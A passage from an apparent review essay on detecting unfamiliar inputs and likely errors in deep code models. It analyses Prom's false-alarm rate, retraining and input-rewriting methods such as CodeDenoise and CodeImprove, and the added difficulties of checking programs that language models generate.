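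The models in these tests make far more errors than most operators would see. Let b be the share of predictions that are wrong. Prom misses 3.8% of these wrong predictions, and its precision of 86.0% implies false alarms equal to about 15.7% of their number. Its overall accuracy is 86.8%, so 0.038b + 0.157b = 0.132, which gives b ≈ 68%. Prom therefore flags about a third of all correct predictions. Wang and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 14%, but this seems to be the share of alarms that are wrong. My estimate is approximate because it treats averages over several tasks as one test. If Prom behaved the same way with a model that was wrong 10% of the time, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

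Prom also provides the best evidence that detection can improve a code model's performance on its own task. Wang and colleagues found correct answers for up to 5% of the flagged inputs and retrained the models with them. Performance relative to the best possible choice fell from 0.836 on data like the training data to 0.544 after the shift, and retraining raised it to 0.807. This improvement is measured on all inputs, so it can't come from leaving out hard ones.

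Newly labelled programs from the new source would probably have produced some of the improvement even if Prom had not selected them. The approach is also most attractive where labels are easy to obtain. For example, running a program on both a CPU and a GPU shows which is faster. Labels are harder to obtain for vulnerability detection, where someone has to read each function, and for code search, where users have to indicate which result was right.

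### Changing the input instead of rejecting it

Retraining takes time, and rejecting an input leaves the user without an answer. A third option is to leave the model unchanged and rewrite the input so that the model can handle it. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023) did this with CodeDenoise, in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*. They tested it on 18 models, built from three pre-trained networks and six datasets, and report that it consistently beat the alternatives.

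*CodeImprove Program Adaptation for Deep Code Models* (2025) uses a detector to find inputs that are "out-of-scope", meaning beyond what the model can handle, and then tries to rewrite them so that they are in scope. Because "out-of-scope" depends on the model's ability rather than the code's origin, the check is closer to error prediction than to OOD detection.

Programs suit this approach because the same behaviour can be written in many ways. If a vulnerability detector fails on a function with a `while` loop, it may succeed on an equivalent version with a `for` loop. The rewrite must preserve the function's behaviour, because if it accidentally removed the vulnerability, the model would call the function safe, which would be wrong for the original. The system must also choose among an enormous number of possible rewrites without knowing the correct answer.

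If the system rejects inputs that the detector flags, each false alarm leaves the user without an answer. If the system rewrites them instead, a false alarm wastes some computation but does harm only if the model's answer changes from right to wrong. A detector with too many false alarms to be useful as a filter could therefore still be acceptable for rewriting.

### Models that write code

Yan and colleagues argue that unfamiliar input may harm large language models that write code more than it harms small encoders, because each new token depends on the ones before it and errors accumulate. If each token in a 200-token program had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole program would be right 82% of the time. At 99.5% per token, this falls to 37%. Real tokens are not independent and many different programs can be correct, but the example shows how a small drop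 in accuracy per token can make a long program much less likely to be right.

The researchers have not tested COOD+ on models that generate code, but parts of it would transfer easily. A request and the program written for it form a pair much like a comment and its function, and an encoder could score how well they match. This score would be available in use, unlike the one in the search experiment, because the program exists before anyone decides whether to accept it.

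A generated program is harder to catch when it seems to match the request but is wrong. For example, a request to sort a list from largest to smallest may produce a tidy function that sorts it from smallest to largest. COOD, which misses misused variables, would probably accept this function. COOD+ might do better, but only if its training outliers resembled the mistakes that language models make. Injected variable swaps may not resemble those mistakes.

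It is also unclear what "familiar" means for a model trained on a large part of the world's public code. Few users know what was in the training data, so most can't reliably assemble a sample of familiar requests. A company can define "familiar" by its own past requests, but a request that is new to the company may be routine for the model.

Error prediction avoids this difficulty, and running generated code is an unusually direct way to check it. If the user supplies tests, the system can withhold any program that fails them. Without tests, the system can generate several programs and compare what they do, which is better than comparing their text. Suppose a model writes `return a + b` half of the time and `return b + a` the other half. Each version has a probability of only 50%, but for numbers the two always give the same result, so the split does not reflect uncertainty about what the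 program should do.

A model's programs can all agree and still be wrong if it misinterprets the request the same way every time. A check based on agreement would accept these programs, so it can fail on unfamiliar requests, just as a classifier can be confident but wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Tests can also miss mistakes, particularly tests written by the same model.

*On the Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) proposes adapting the inputs to code language models, without changing the models' parameters, for both code generation and classification. It points out that these models still make notable mistakes even when their training data is up to date. An OOD detector can't be expected to catch such mistakes, because they occur on familiar input.
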